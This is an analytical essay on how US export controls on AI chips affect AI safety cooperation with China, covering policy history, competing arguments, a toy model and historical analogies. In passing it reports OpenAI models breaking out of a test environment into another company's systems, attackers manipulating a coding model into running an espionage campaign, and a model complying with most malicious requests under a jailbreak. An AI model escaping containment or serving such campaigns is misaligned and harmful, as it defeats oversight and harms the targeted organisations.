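# How Export Controls on AI Chips Affect International Cooperation on AI Safety

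## The chip controls and the forms of safety cooperation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so.

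Over the same years, governments, companies and researchers have tried to cooperate across borders on AI safety, the work of finding out whether AI systems can cause serious harm and preventing it. This cooperation depends on people in different countries sharing information, such as how to test an AI model or what went wrong with one. Chip policy and safety cooperation are separate activities, but the same governments run both. In the United States, the Commerce Department does both. It contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces most American export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

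### Why a government can restrict AI chips

The three technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and officials can count them, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which uses enough electricity to be hard to hide.

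Few firms can make such chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design them, but most of the manufacturing happens in Asia. According to Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, logic chips, which do the calculating, are made in Taiwan, South Korea and lately Japan, while memory chips are made in South Korea, Japan and China. The factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the newest generation of these machines, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

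Some of these bottlenecks are outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. It also needs allied governments to pass their own restrictions, but CSIS finds that most of them have much weaker legal powers to do so.

Chips are also only one input to AI development. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have disproved the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, though it concedes that the controls leave Chinese companies with less compute. How well the controls work matters less for safety cooperation than one might expect, because Beijing can resent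 an attempt to hold it back whether or not the attempt succeeds.

### The rules from October 2022 to early 2026

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, required licences for advanced chips and supercomputer components bound for China and for many chipmaking tools. They also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. CSIS calls this a reversal of nearly thirty years of trade policy. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed under the threshold, but BIS later judged that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

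The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. Nvidia had kept its substitutes legal by slowing the links between chips. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) summarises the rules BIS introduced to close it, which dropped link speed as a criterion and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. The rules also covered any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it took delivery.

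In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to its export controls. It also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List. Nobody may send controlled American items to the foreign organisations on this list without a licence. China almost immediately banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2024).

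The outgoing Biden administration extended the controls from China to the whole world in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion allotted countries fixed amounts of computing power and, for the first time, controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its staff not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the framework would have "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries". This is a rare official admission that chip controls can damage goodwill, although it came from an administration criticising its predecessor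 and did not refer to relations with China.

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fit under the 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported that the company faced a $5.5 billion charge as a result. In July the government said that it would let sales resume, and in August, according to Fortune (2025), President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China.

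A larger relaxation followed on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now judge each export application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The exporter has to show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and it may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to check the chips, and the buyer has to screen customers who want to rent their computing power remotely. Triolo notes that, as of late February, these conditions had prevented any exports from being approved. By April a committee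 of the House of Representatives was advancing bills to tighten the controls again.

The stated purpose of the chip controls has changed over time. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said that China used the restricted items to "produce advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", to speed up military decisions and to "commit human rights abuses". Six days later, at a briefing summarised by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS also adopted an aim from a speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two primary objectives: "slowing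 the PRC's development of advanced AI" that could change warfare, and "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". In January 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler justified allowing H200 sales by saying that they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026).

People who know the system well disagree about which of these aims is the real one. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for the view that export controls were never meant to preserve American dominance. But Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

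The purpose of the controls matters for cooperation, at least in principle. If the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, officials on both sides can treat the safety of civilian AI as a separate subject. If the aim is to slow Chinese AI as a whole, a Chinese official has some reason to suspect that an American request for safety information serves the same end. The licence conditions of January 2026 cover supply, customers and chip performance, but not how safely the buyer will develop AI, so Washington has not used this rule to obtain safety commitments in exchange for chips.

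### What the parties could share

Safety cooperation covers activities with very different stakes. The table ranks six of them, from least to most sensitive, by how much harm a hostile recipient could do with what it learns.

| Form | Who shares | What the receiver gains |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials, or outside experts and former officials in unofficial "Track Two" meetings | A sense of what the other side fears, and someone to call in a crisis |
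| Published research | University and company scientists | Findings that everyone else can read too |
| Test methods | Developers and AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models | The means to look for the same dangers in its own models |
| Test results | The same bodies | Evidence of what one particular model can do and where its safeguards fail |
| Incident reports | Developers, victims and security agencies | Warning of a failure or attack in time to guard against it |
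| Access to models | Developers, with a licence where the law requires one | The chance to run its own tests or, with the weights, the model itself |

Sharing test methods is riskier than sharing published research. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in dangerous ways, and some evaluations contain dangerous material themselves. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, for example, requires writing questions about making pathogens. Sharing results is riskier still, because readers can learn from them which model to misuse and for what.

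An assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what a receiver can learn from test results. The British and American testing bodies published it jointly in July 2026, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises it. On a benchmark of 41 recent software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) did so on about twenty. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not describe those models as customers use them. Defenders can still use the results, but two allies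 produced them together about a third country's product, which is much easier than the United States and China exchanging results about their own models.

The ranking is an average, and individual cases can differ from it. A report on a flaw may be harmless once engineers have fixed it, but before then it amounts to instructions for an attack. Some incident reports also contain an accusation. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group had manipulated its coding system into conducting most of an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Security teams in any country could use the report, but Anthropic also attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group working for the Chinese state, which made the report unlikely to open a conversation with Beijing.

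Access to models ranks highest because it gives the receiver a working system, and governments have begun to treat it that way. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone, including allied governments.

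### How the controls could affect sharing

None of the six forms of cooperation requires shipping chips. If the controls affect safety cooperation, they mostly do so indirectly, by changing what people are willing to share, what they believe the law allows, or whom they still work with. The question is whether a given government, company or scientist would have shared more or less if the United States had not restricted chips. The controls may reduce sharing by causing resentment, but they may also increase it by giving the weaker side something to ask for in negotiations or by leaving the stronger side secure enough to be generous.

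Chip controls can affect safety cooperation most directly through bargaining. A government can make cooperation depend on a concession over chips, a tactic that international relations scholars call linkage, or it can hold back because it expects its rival to gain more from the exchange. Such tactics would show in official talks, when one side cancels a meeting or spends it arguing about trade. The controls can also affect cooperation less visibly, through the law. American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as hardware, and a cautious university lawyer may stop an exchange that the rules permit. Joint research could suffer for that reason, or because a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List is a risky partner. The exchange of test results and incident reports could suffer too, and it needs more trust than co-writing a paper does.

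The controls can also affect cooperation more slowly, through industry. If they push China to replace foreign chips with its own, Chinese and American AI will come to run on different hardware, and any future agreement that relies on checking chips will have to cover both kinds. Other governments that depend on Washington for chips may also be more cautious about what they share with Beijing.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the controls from that of other events since 2022. Washington has both tightened and loosened the controls, so researchers can compare what people shared before and after each change. This comparison is the nearest thing to an experiment, but other changes on nearly the same dates confound it.

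Tariffs make it hardest to isolate the effects of the chip controls. The United States relaxed its H200 controls at the same time as it imposed a new tariff on chips of the same class, as Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The effects are even harder to separate in spring 2025. Triolo treats the licensing regime that China imposed on seven rare earth elements on 4 April as a response to American chip controls. It may partly have been, but Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier, and the H20 restriction, which might seem the obvious trigger, came five days after the licensing regime. The mineral bans of December 2024 are much easier to attribute to chip controls, because China announced them in response to new chip rules, immediately after those rules were issued.

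Disputes over Taiwan can stop cooperation regardless of chip controls. Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022, two months before the first chip rules, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. Visa policy affects which Chinese scientists can study or attend conferences in the United States, so export controls may not be the cause of any fall in joint papers after 2022. American developers have also accused Chinese competitors of copying their models by training on the outputs, and a company that believes this has a reason to keep its methods private even without chip controls.

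AI incidents also make the effect of the chip controls harder to isolate, because they can either encourage or discourage cooperation. The 2025 espionage campaign gave Americans a grievance against China. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, which gave both governments a worry that neither could blame on the other. If officials share more after that summer, the breach and the H200 rule could each be a reason, and the timing alone would not show which.

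## Arguments that chip denial makes rivals more or less willing to share

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. American specialists were already arguing about what such talks would mean for chip export controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, some thought safety talks required Washington to keep or tighten the controls, others thought Washington would have to loosen them, and a third group wanted to keep chips out of the talks altogether. Each view depends on a guess about how officials react when one country restricts another.

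Two ideas from international relations help compare these arguments. The first is relative gains. Suppose a safety technique would benefit both countries but help China more. A government that looked only at its own benefit would share it, but one that worries about relative gains might refuse, because a rival that gains more from an exchange ends up stronger by comparison.

The second is linkage, which can be an offer (to sell a rival chips if it reports accidents) or a threat (to cut it off unless it does). Either way, the government has to be willing to change the restriction. Using chip controls to gain cooperation therefore conflicts with using them to preserve a lead, because every chip that Washington sells as part of a bargain reduces the lead.

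### Why a lead might make cooperation easier

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the summit that he doubted the United States and China would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. Domino Theory points out that he did not say how much of the US lead he credited to export controls. He also said the talks were meant to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors". That is an easy subject for rivals to discuss, since keeping a model from a terrorist group gives neither government an advantage over the other.

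Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a longer argument published the same week, calls for tighter chip controls and for action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and hopes to extend this lead to between one and two years. It gives two reasons why a longer lead would help safety. If Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. A large lead would also give Americans more influence over how Chinese developers handle safety. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts, and that these talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

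Anthropic competes with the companies that would lose access to chips, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its evidence also supports only part of the argument. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. American government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but those developers were already behind and short of chips. The figures don't show that falling further behind would make them more careful or more open.

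Anthropic's conduct gives some support to the argument about American caution. In April 2026 the company announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and it held the model back from public release. A company with a close rival might have found that harder. But Anthropic's lead did not make it willing to share the model with China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recount that Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Access is the most sensitive form of sharing, so the refusal is weak evidence about willingness to share test methods or incident reports. Still, a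 country with a secure lead is as free to refuse to share as it is to share.

MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the Mythos announcement as the turning point in the effort to restart official talks on AI risk. That fits Bessent's view that a country that is behind has reason to negotiate, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a model capable of finding flaws in everyone's software frightened both governments. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Someone who sees the situation that way might want talks, or might want China to build a comparable capability.

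Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, told Politico that Washington should pair safety talks with tighter controls, so that it is free to design the AI rules it thinks best and can then push China to adopt them. He thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up.

None of these people proposes selling China chips in exchange for safety commitments. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) includes that kind of trade in a "strategy of leverage", one of three approaches to AI exports that it describes without endorsing any. Under this strategy, Washington would let a country buy American chips if it agreed to conditions such as reporting AI incidents, protecting model weights against theft, setting up an AI safety institute, or keeping a register of its advanced chips. Lennart Heim of the research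 organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI want to limit the conditions to AI safety and security. Others would ask for more, such as distance from the Chinese company Huawei or support in United Nations votes.

The strategy has had some success, but not with China. Winter-Levy is writing about "swing states" such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 reportedly gave up its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment while Microsoft sought licences to send it American technology. G42 had only one government to satisfy and no comparable supplier elsewhere. Such deals are meant to exclude China, which is building its own supply of chips, and that will reduce the value of any American offer.

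Winter-Levy's account also shows that if American officials overestimate the value of their chips, they lose the deal and offend the customer. Licensing delays in the G42 case gave Chinese officials material to portray the United States to the Emiratis as arrogant and unreliable. Beijing may also doubt that an American promise would last. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". After the reversals over the H20 chip, a Chinese negotiator would be unwise to make a permanent concession in return for a licence that the next bill could cancel.

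### Why denial might make Beijing less willing

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, has argued for years that chip controls damage safety cooperation. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he writes that American policy "has blocked" progress towards an international system for AI safety, because no set of rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies. The essay draws on his earlier work with the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, in which they argued that nobody can win an AI arms race between the United States and China. Triolo also notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

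Triolo replied to Anthropic's policy paper that the company had not explained how deeper cooperation on safety would continue despite the diplomatic effects of stricter chip denial. He wrote that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

Resentment could produce this result, but so could a reasonable inference about American motives. As the previous section described, American officials have named slowing China's development of advanced AI as an aim of the controls. A Chinese official who has read that will wonder whether a proposal for stricter safety testing is meant to slow it further. Such an official could cite McGuire, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote as hoping for safety agreements that would "place some constraints on China's development of AI", alongside modest constraints on American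 capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander also predict that if Washington uses the talks to discourage Chinese companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, Beijing will see this as another attempt to hold back its industry.

Triolo's claim that American policy has "blocked" cooperation is too strong, however, because chip denial has not stopped China from talking about AI safety or organising its own work on it. In 2024, two years after the first chip rules, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Triolo attended a meeting in Paris at which China presented a new network of AI safety organisations. The agreement of May 2026 came while most of the controls were still in force.

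Chip denial may still have reduced how much China shares, which is harder to observe. Triolo reports that American blacklists make it complicated for several leading Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences, and that no leading Chinese AI company attended a 2025 meeting in Singapore where scientists agreed on priorities for safety research. He does not show that the controls caused their absence, which could have had other causes. But the blacklists could reduce sharing by making it harder to attend such meetings, even if nobody in Beijing resented them.

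People who see the controls as a hostile act disagree about what to do with them. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls them "an act of aggression" and observes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. He therefore thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Triolo would also reduce some controls, such as those on chips for running finished models, but to build confidence between the two governments rather than to get something in return.

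Both proposals depend on how much goodwill a relaxation would recover. Some of the damage may be permanent, because Beijing has learned that Washington is prepared to cut off its access to chips and will plan for that whatever the current rules are. Ending a restriction could still lead to better relations than keeping it. The United States relaxed its rules on the H200 chip in January 2026, four months before the agreement to talk. Triolo could cite this sequence to support his view, but Bessent credits the agreement to the American lead.

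### Keeping chips out of safety talks

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, would avoid the bargaining problem by having each country improve safety for its own reasons. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The two governments would share information about emerging threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities in AI models, but neither would make promises in exchange for the other's. He expects both to benefit, since American researchers have more experience testing the most advanced models and Chinese officials have more experience regulating AI.

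Sheehan insists that China must not use the talks to trade safety work for looser chip controls. He argues that safety work is difficult and never finished, so a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Beijing only wants such a trade, he says, Washington should walk away. This argument is convincing for research, where effort and honesty are hard to check from outside, but less so for single acts that the other side can observe. For example, a government that agreed to report a certain kind of accident within 48 hours in exchange for chips would either send the reports or not, whatever its officials thought about safety.

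MacCarthy and Schonander reach the same conclusion as Sheehan and apply it to both sides. They argue that China should not get chips in exchange for safety concessions, and that the United States should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do. They would start with a few technical subjects, such as cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example of how an understanding could emerge. Each government already intended to keep humans in control, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so. McGuire agrees that the talks should not cover export controls, even though he wants to tighten them. Triolo's argument implies that tightening controls while holding separate safety talks will fail.

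The main difficulty is that Washington cannot separate safety talks from chip controls by itself. If chips are off the agenda, the controls stay in place, which suits the United States better than China. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Within the US government, the Commerce Department also handles both subjects. Chinese officials may accept the arrangement if they decide that the safety information is worth accepting those terms.

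### A simple model of the decision to share

A small model makes it easier to see where these people disagree. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose State A leads in AI and has a technique that would make accidents less likely in the systems of a rival, State B. It shares the technique when

Δp · d > r · g

Δp is the reduction in the chance that B has a serious accident, and d is the harm that such an accident would do to A. Their product is A's expected benefit from sharing. A weighs this benefit against g, the capability that B gains from the technique, multiplied by r, the weight that A puts on that gain. If r is zero, A does not care whether B becomes more capable, and if r is one, A counts every unit of B's gain as a unit of its own loss.

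Suppose Δp is 0.02, d is 100 and g is 5. Sharing then brings A a benefit of Δp × d = 2 and a loss of r × g. A shares if r is 0.3, because the loss is 1.5, but not if r is 0.5, because the loss is 2.5. The decision changes at r = 0.4, even though the technique, the accident and the harm stay the same.

Chip controls could raise or lower r. If they give A a secure lead, its officials may worry less about small gains by B, and r could fall from 0.5 to 0.3. This is the hopeful reading of Bessent and Anthropic. But if a government spends years telling its officials to maintain the largest possible lead, they may come to treat every gain by B as a danger, and r could rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Officials who have helped keep a chip out of China may also worry about sending a technique there.

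Whether A shares also depends on the technique. Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If B originally had an 8% chance of an accident, a 25% reduction would lower it to 6%, giving the Δp of 0.02 used above. If g falls from 5 to 2, A shares at any r below 1, so a fairly anxious government would agree to share. A technique that also saves computing power can have the opposite effect, because a rival short of chips would find it especially valuable. The controls themselves would then raise g. The table compares these cases.

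| Situation | r | g | Benefit to A | Cost to A | Does A share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feels secure in its lead | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A fears losing its lead | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | No |
| A fears losing its lead, but the technique adds little capability | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A feels secure, but the technique saves scarce computing power | 0.3 | 8 | 2 | 2.4 | No |

So far B has had no say, but an exchange needs two willing parties. Let b be what B gains from taking part and h the cost to B of working with a country that restricts it. That cost includes resentment, embarrassment at home, and the suspicion that the offer is a trick. B may also hope that by refusing for now it will obtain a concession on chips. If the concession is worth c and B thinks that holding out has a probability q of winning it, B takes part only when

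b > h + q · c

Suppose b is 3 and h is 1. If B sees a 20% chance (q) of winning a concession worth 15 by holding out, then holding out is worth 3. B refuses to join because the benefit of 3 is less than h plus the value of holding out, which total 4. If A convinces B that chips will never be part of the bargain, q falls to zero and B joins, since 3 is more than 1. This example gives the strongest support for Sheehan's rule against bargaining.

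The rule fails if the grievance is larger. If h is 4, B refuses even if it expects no concession, because the benefit of joining is only 3. A could still persuade B to join by offering a concession worth 2 as a reward, as Mallaby advises, which would raise the benefit to 5. Sheehan gives the opposite advice, and each would be right for a different value of h. Nobody has measured h, and Chinese officials have an interest in exaggerating it.

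The model treats sharing as a single decision, but governments remember how the last exchange went. It also assumes that A knows how much capability a technique will add, which even the technique's inventors may not know. Finally, it leaves out B's own techniques, which B can share or withhold. A country that is behind may guard its few advantages closely, so denial could raise r in Beijing as well as in Washington.

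### Nuclear safety technology under embargo

Rivals have faced this decision before, over nuclear weapons. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four American decisions, involving the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around the turn of the century, and Russia after the Cold War. One of the technologies involved was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

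The Kennedy administration let Moscow know about these locks, and in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech. The United States and its allies were restricting strategic exports to the Soviet bloc at the time and continued to do so. Three decades later, Washington declined to help China with the same kind of lock, although the Cold War was over and American and Chinese weapons scientists were in contact.

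Ding attributes the difference largely to the technology. In 1962 Soviet engineers needed little more than the idea, which a speech could convey without exposing the design of American warheads. Later locks were more complex and more closely tied to the weapon, so helping another country use them required long discussions between experts about sensitive matters. Russia did receive this kind of help in the 1990s, after scientists from American and Russian laboratories had built working relationships.

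Four cases are too few to settle much, but they count against any simple rule about how denial affects sharing. The United States was restricting strategic exports to both the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in the 1990s, but it shared the locks only with the Soviet Union. In the model's terms, g was small when Moscow needed only an idea and larger when Beijing would have needed a long technical exchange. The Soviet case supports Sheehan's view that a government can restrict a rival's technology and share safety knowledge at the same time. It also shows the advantage of publishing. The Soviet government could learn the idea without accepting an offer or meeting with Americans, so its grievances hardly mattered.

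The longer history of nuclear cooperation with China gives more support to Triolo's argument. American scientists began trying to revive contacts in 1963, while Washington maintained a near-total trade embargo on China, but *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that they made little progress. President Nixon relaxed the embargo in 1971 and visited Beijing the next year. About five scientific delegations a year then travelled in each direction until 1977, and the number of exchanges tripled in 1979, when the two governments established full diplomatic relations. The embargo was not the only obstacle to the earlier efforts, because the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing and the Cultural Revolution had disrupted Chinese science.

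Once relations improved, the United States and China shared safety knowledge while keeping secrets. In April 1979 a Chinese delegation visited the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and heard about reactor safety and the protection of nuclear materials. When another delegation came that June, its hosts kept it away from classified work. Hecker, a former director of the laboratory who took part in some of this history, credits cooperation with helping China to build a modern system of nuclear regulation and to guard its nuclear materials better. He wants to correct the belief that China built its weapons programme mainly on stolen American secrets. Accusations of spying ended the contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories in the late 1990s.

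Official cooperation on nuclear security later recovered and then broke down again. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement", although unofficial experts met at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026). NTI blames the rivalry in general and does not single out chip controls. Its account suggests that the plan to keep safety separate could also fail, since few subjects have a stronger case for separate treatment than preventing the theft of nuclear material.

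The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Many AI safety techniques also make a model more useful, such as those that stop it from ignoring instructions, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Sheehan adds that learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning to build it. The American government also owned its locks and knew that they worked. Much of the knowledge about AI safety belongs to private companies that have Chinese rivals, and according to Sheehan, even leading scientists do not know how to keep more powerful systems safe.

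Export controls also affect safety work more directly in AI than they did in the nuclear case. AI researchers need chips to test models and study how they fail, whereas Soviet engineers could put locks on missiles without embargoed American goods. A country that denies a rival chips may therefore leave it with less computing power for safety research. The rival would then have fewer results to share, even if it wanted to share them.

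### The American ban on space cooperation with China

The United States has also directly restricted space cooperation with China. In 2011 Congress added the Wolf Amendment to NASA's budget at the request of Representative Frank Wolf, and has renewed it since. As quoted by New Space Economy, the amendment bars NASA from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless Congress specifically authorises it. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors. The American Security Project notes that the law also covers the White House science office and the National Space Council, and that an exception requires approval from the FBI as well as Congress.

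The law leaves room for cooperation that American officials have rarely used. In 2013, NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system, then reversed the decision and blamed a misunderstanding. Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013) quotes Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists complaining that China "can't even talk to the United States" about coordinating its space science. In 2019, NASA helped monitor a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon after the Chinese space agency told it where and when the spacecraft would come down. CSIS called this the first major cooperation between the two agencies in eight years.

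China's behavior under the Wolf Amendment, the US restriction on space cooperation with China, does not fit the theory that a restricted country stops sharing. When a Chinese probe brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, China invited scientists from every country to apply to study them. The amendment made it hard for American scientists to accept, and Hu and Tang (2024) took some pleasure in their dilemma in *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats*, published in the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The episode shows that a country can resent a restriction and still see an advantage in being open. But China gave up little by making the offer, which also made Washington look petty, so it does not prove that China would share something more sensitive.

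The amendment does not seem to have worked as leverage either. According to a Space Review article arguing for repeal, it has pushed China towards other partners and its own technology, leaving Washington with less influence over the Chinese programme. The article also suggests that Beijing might accept limits on espionage in exchange for cooperation in space, so lifting the ban might still have some bargaining value. At a debate covered by Payload, a defender of the law said that the Chinese military is closely involved in the space programme, including work at prominent universities. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council answered that existing export rules already protect American technology.

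The Wolf Amendment is an imperfect guide to the effect of chip controls. It restricts discussion directly, whereas chip controls do not forbid anyone to discuss AI safety, so one would expect the amendment to do more damage. It also applies mainly to one agency that depends on Congress for its money, while companies, universities and several parts of government all work on AI safety. Losing the chance to study moon rocks does not make Americans less safe, but a failure in a Chinese AI system could harm them.

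Rescue in orbit is a closer parallel, because lives depend on cooperation. The Space Review has explained why an American Dragon capsule was unlikely to help a Chinese Shenzhou spacecraft. The two use different docking mechanisms, and any technical solution would require the two governments to coordinate and would raise fears about technology transfer. The Wolf Amendment is another obstacle. Engineers from both countries would have to solve these problems together before an emergency, when neither side needs rescuing and the risk of giving something away seems more pressing.

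## Government talks on AI risk as the controls changed

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risk on six main occasions since the first chip rules of October 2022. If the controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate, the effect should appear in these meetings first, because a government loses very little by refusing a meeting or spending it on complaints. The table lists each meeting with the changes to the controls that preceded it.

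| Meeting | Chip controls beforehand | Outcome on AI | What officials said about chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Tighter rules on 17 October | A declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which both countries signed | China claimed an equal right for all countries to develop AI |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | No major new rules for seven months | An exchange of views | China protested against American "restrictions and pressure" |
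| Lima, 16 November 2024 | A new limit on Taiwanese-made AI chips about a week earlier | A statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Xi criticised American technology barriers |
| No bilateral AI talks in 2025 | Tighter rules in January, April and September; looser ones in July and December | None | China answered the September rule with controls on rare earths |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Looser rules for the H200 chip in January | An agreement to hold talks | Bessent credited the talks to the American lead |
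| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A move against "loopholes" by early June | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Negotiators kept chips out of the AI talks |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Tighter rules on 16 November | By the American account, human involvement in major military decisions | Nothing in Trump's opening remarks or China's account |

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

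The United States tightened its export controls on AI chips fifteen days before the British government opened a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China still sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Wu told the other delegates that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI. His remark could be read as a complaint about the controls, but the declaration did not mention them. Signing was also easy for China because the declaration was not binding and more than two dozen other governments signed it.

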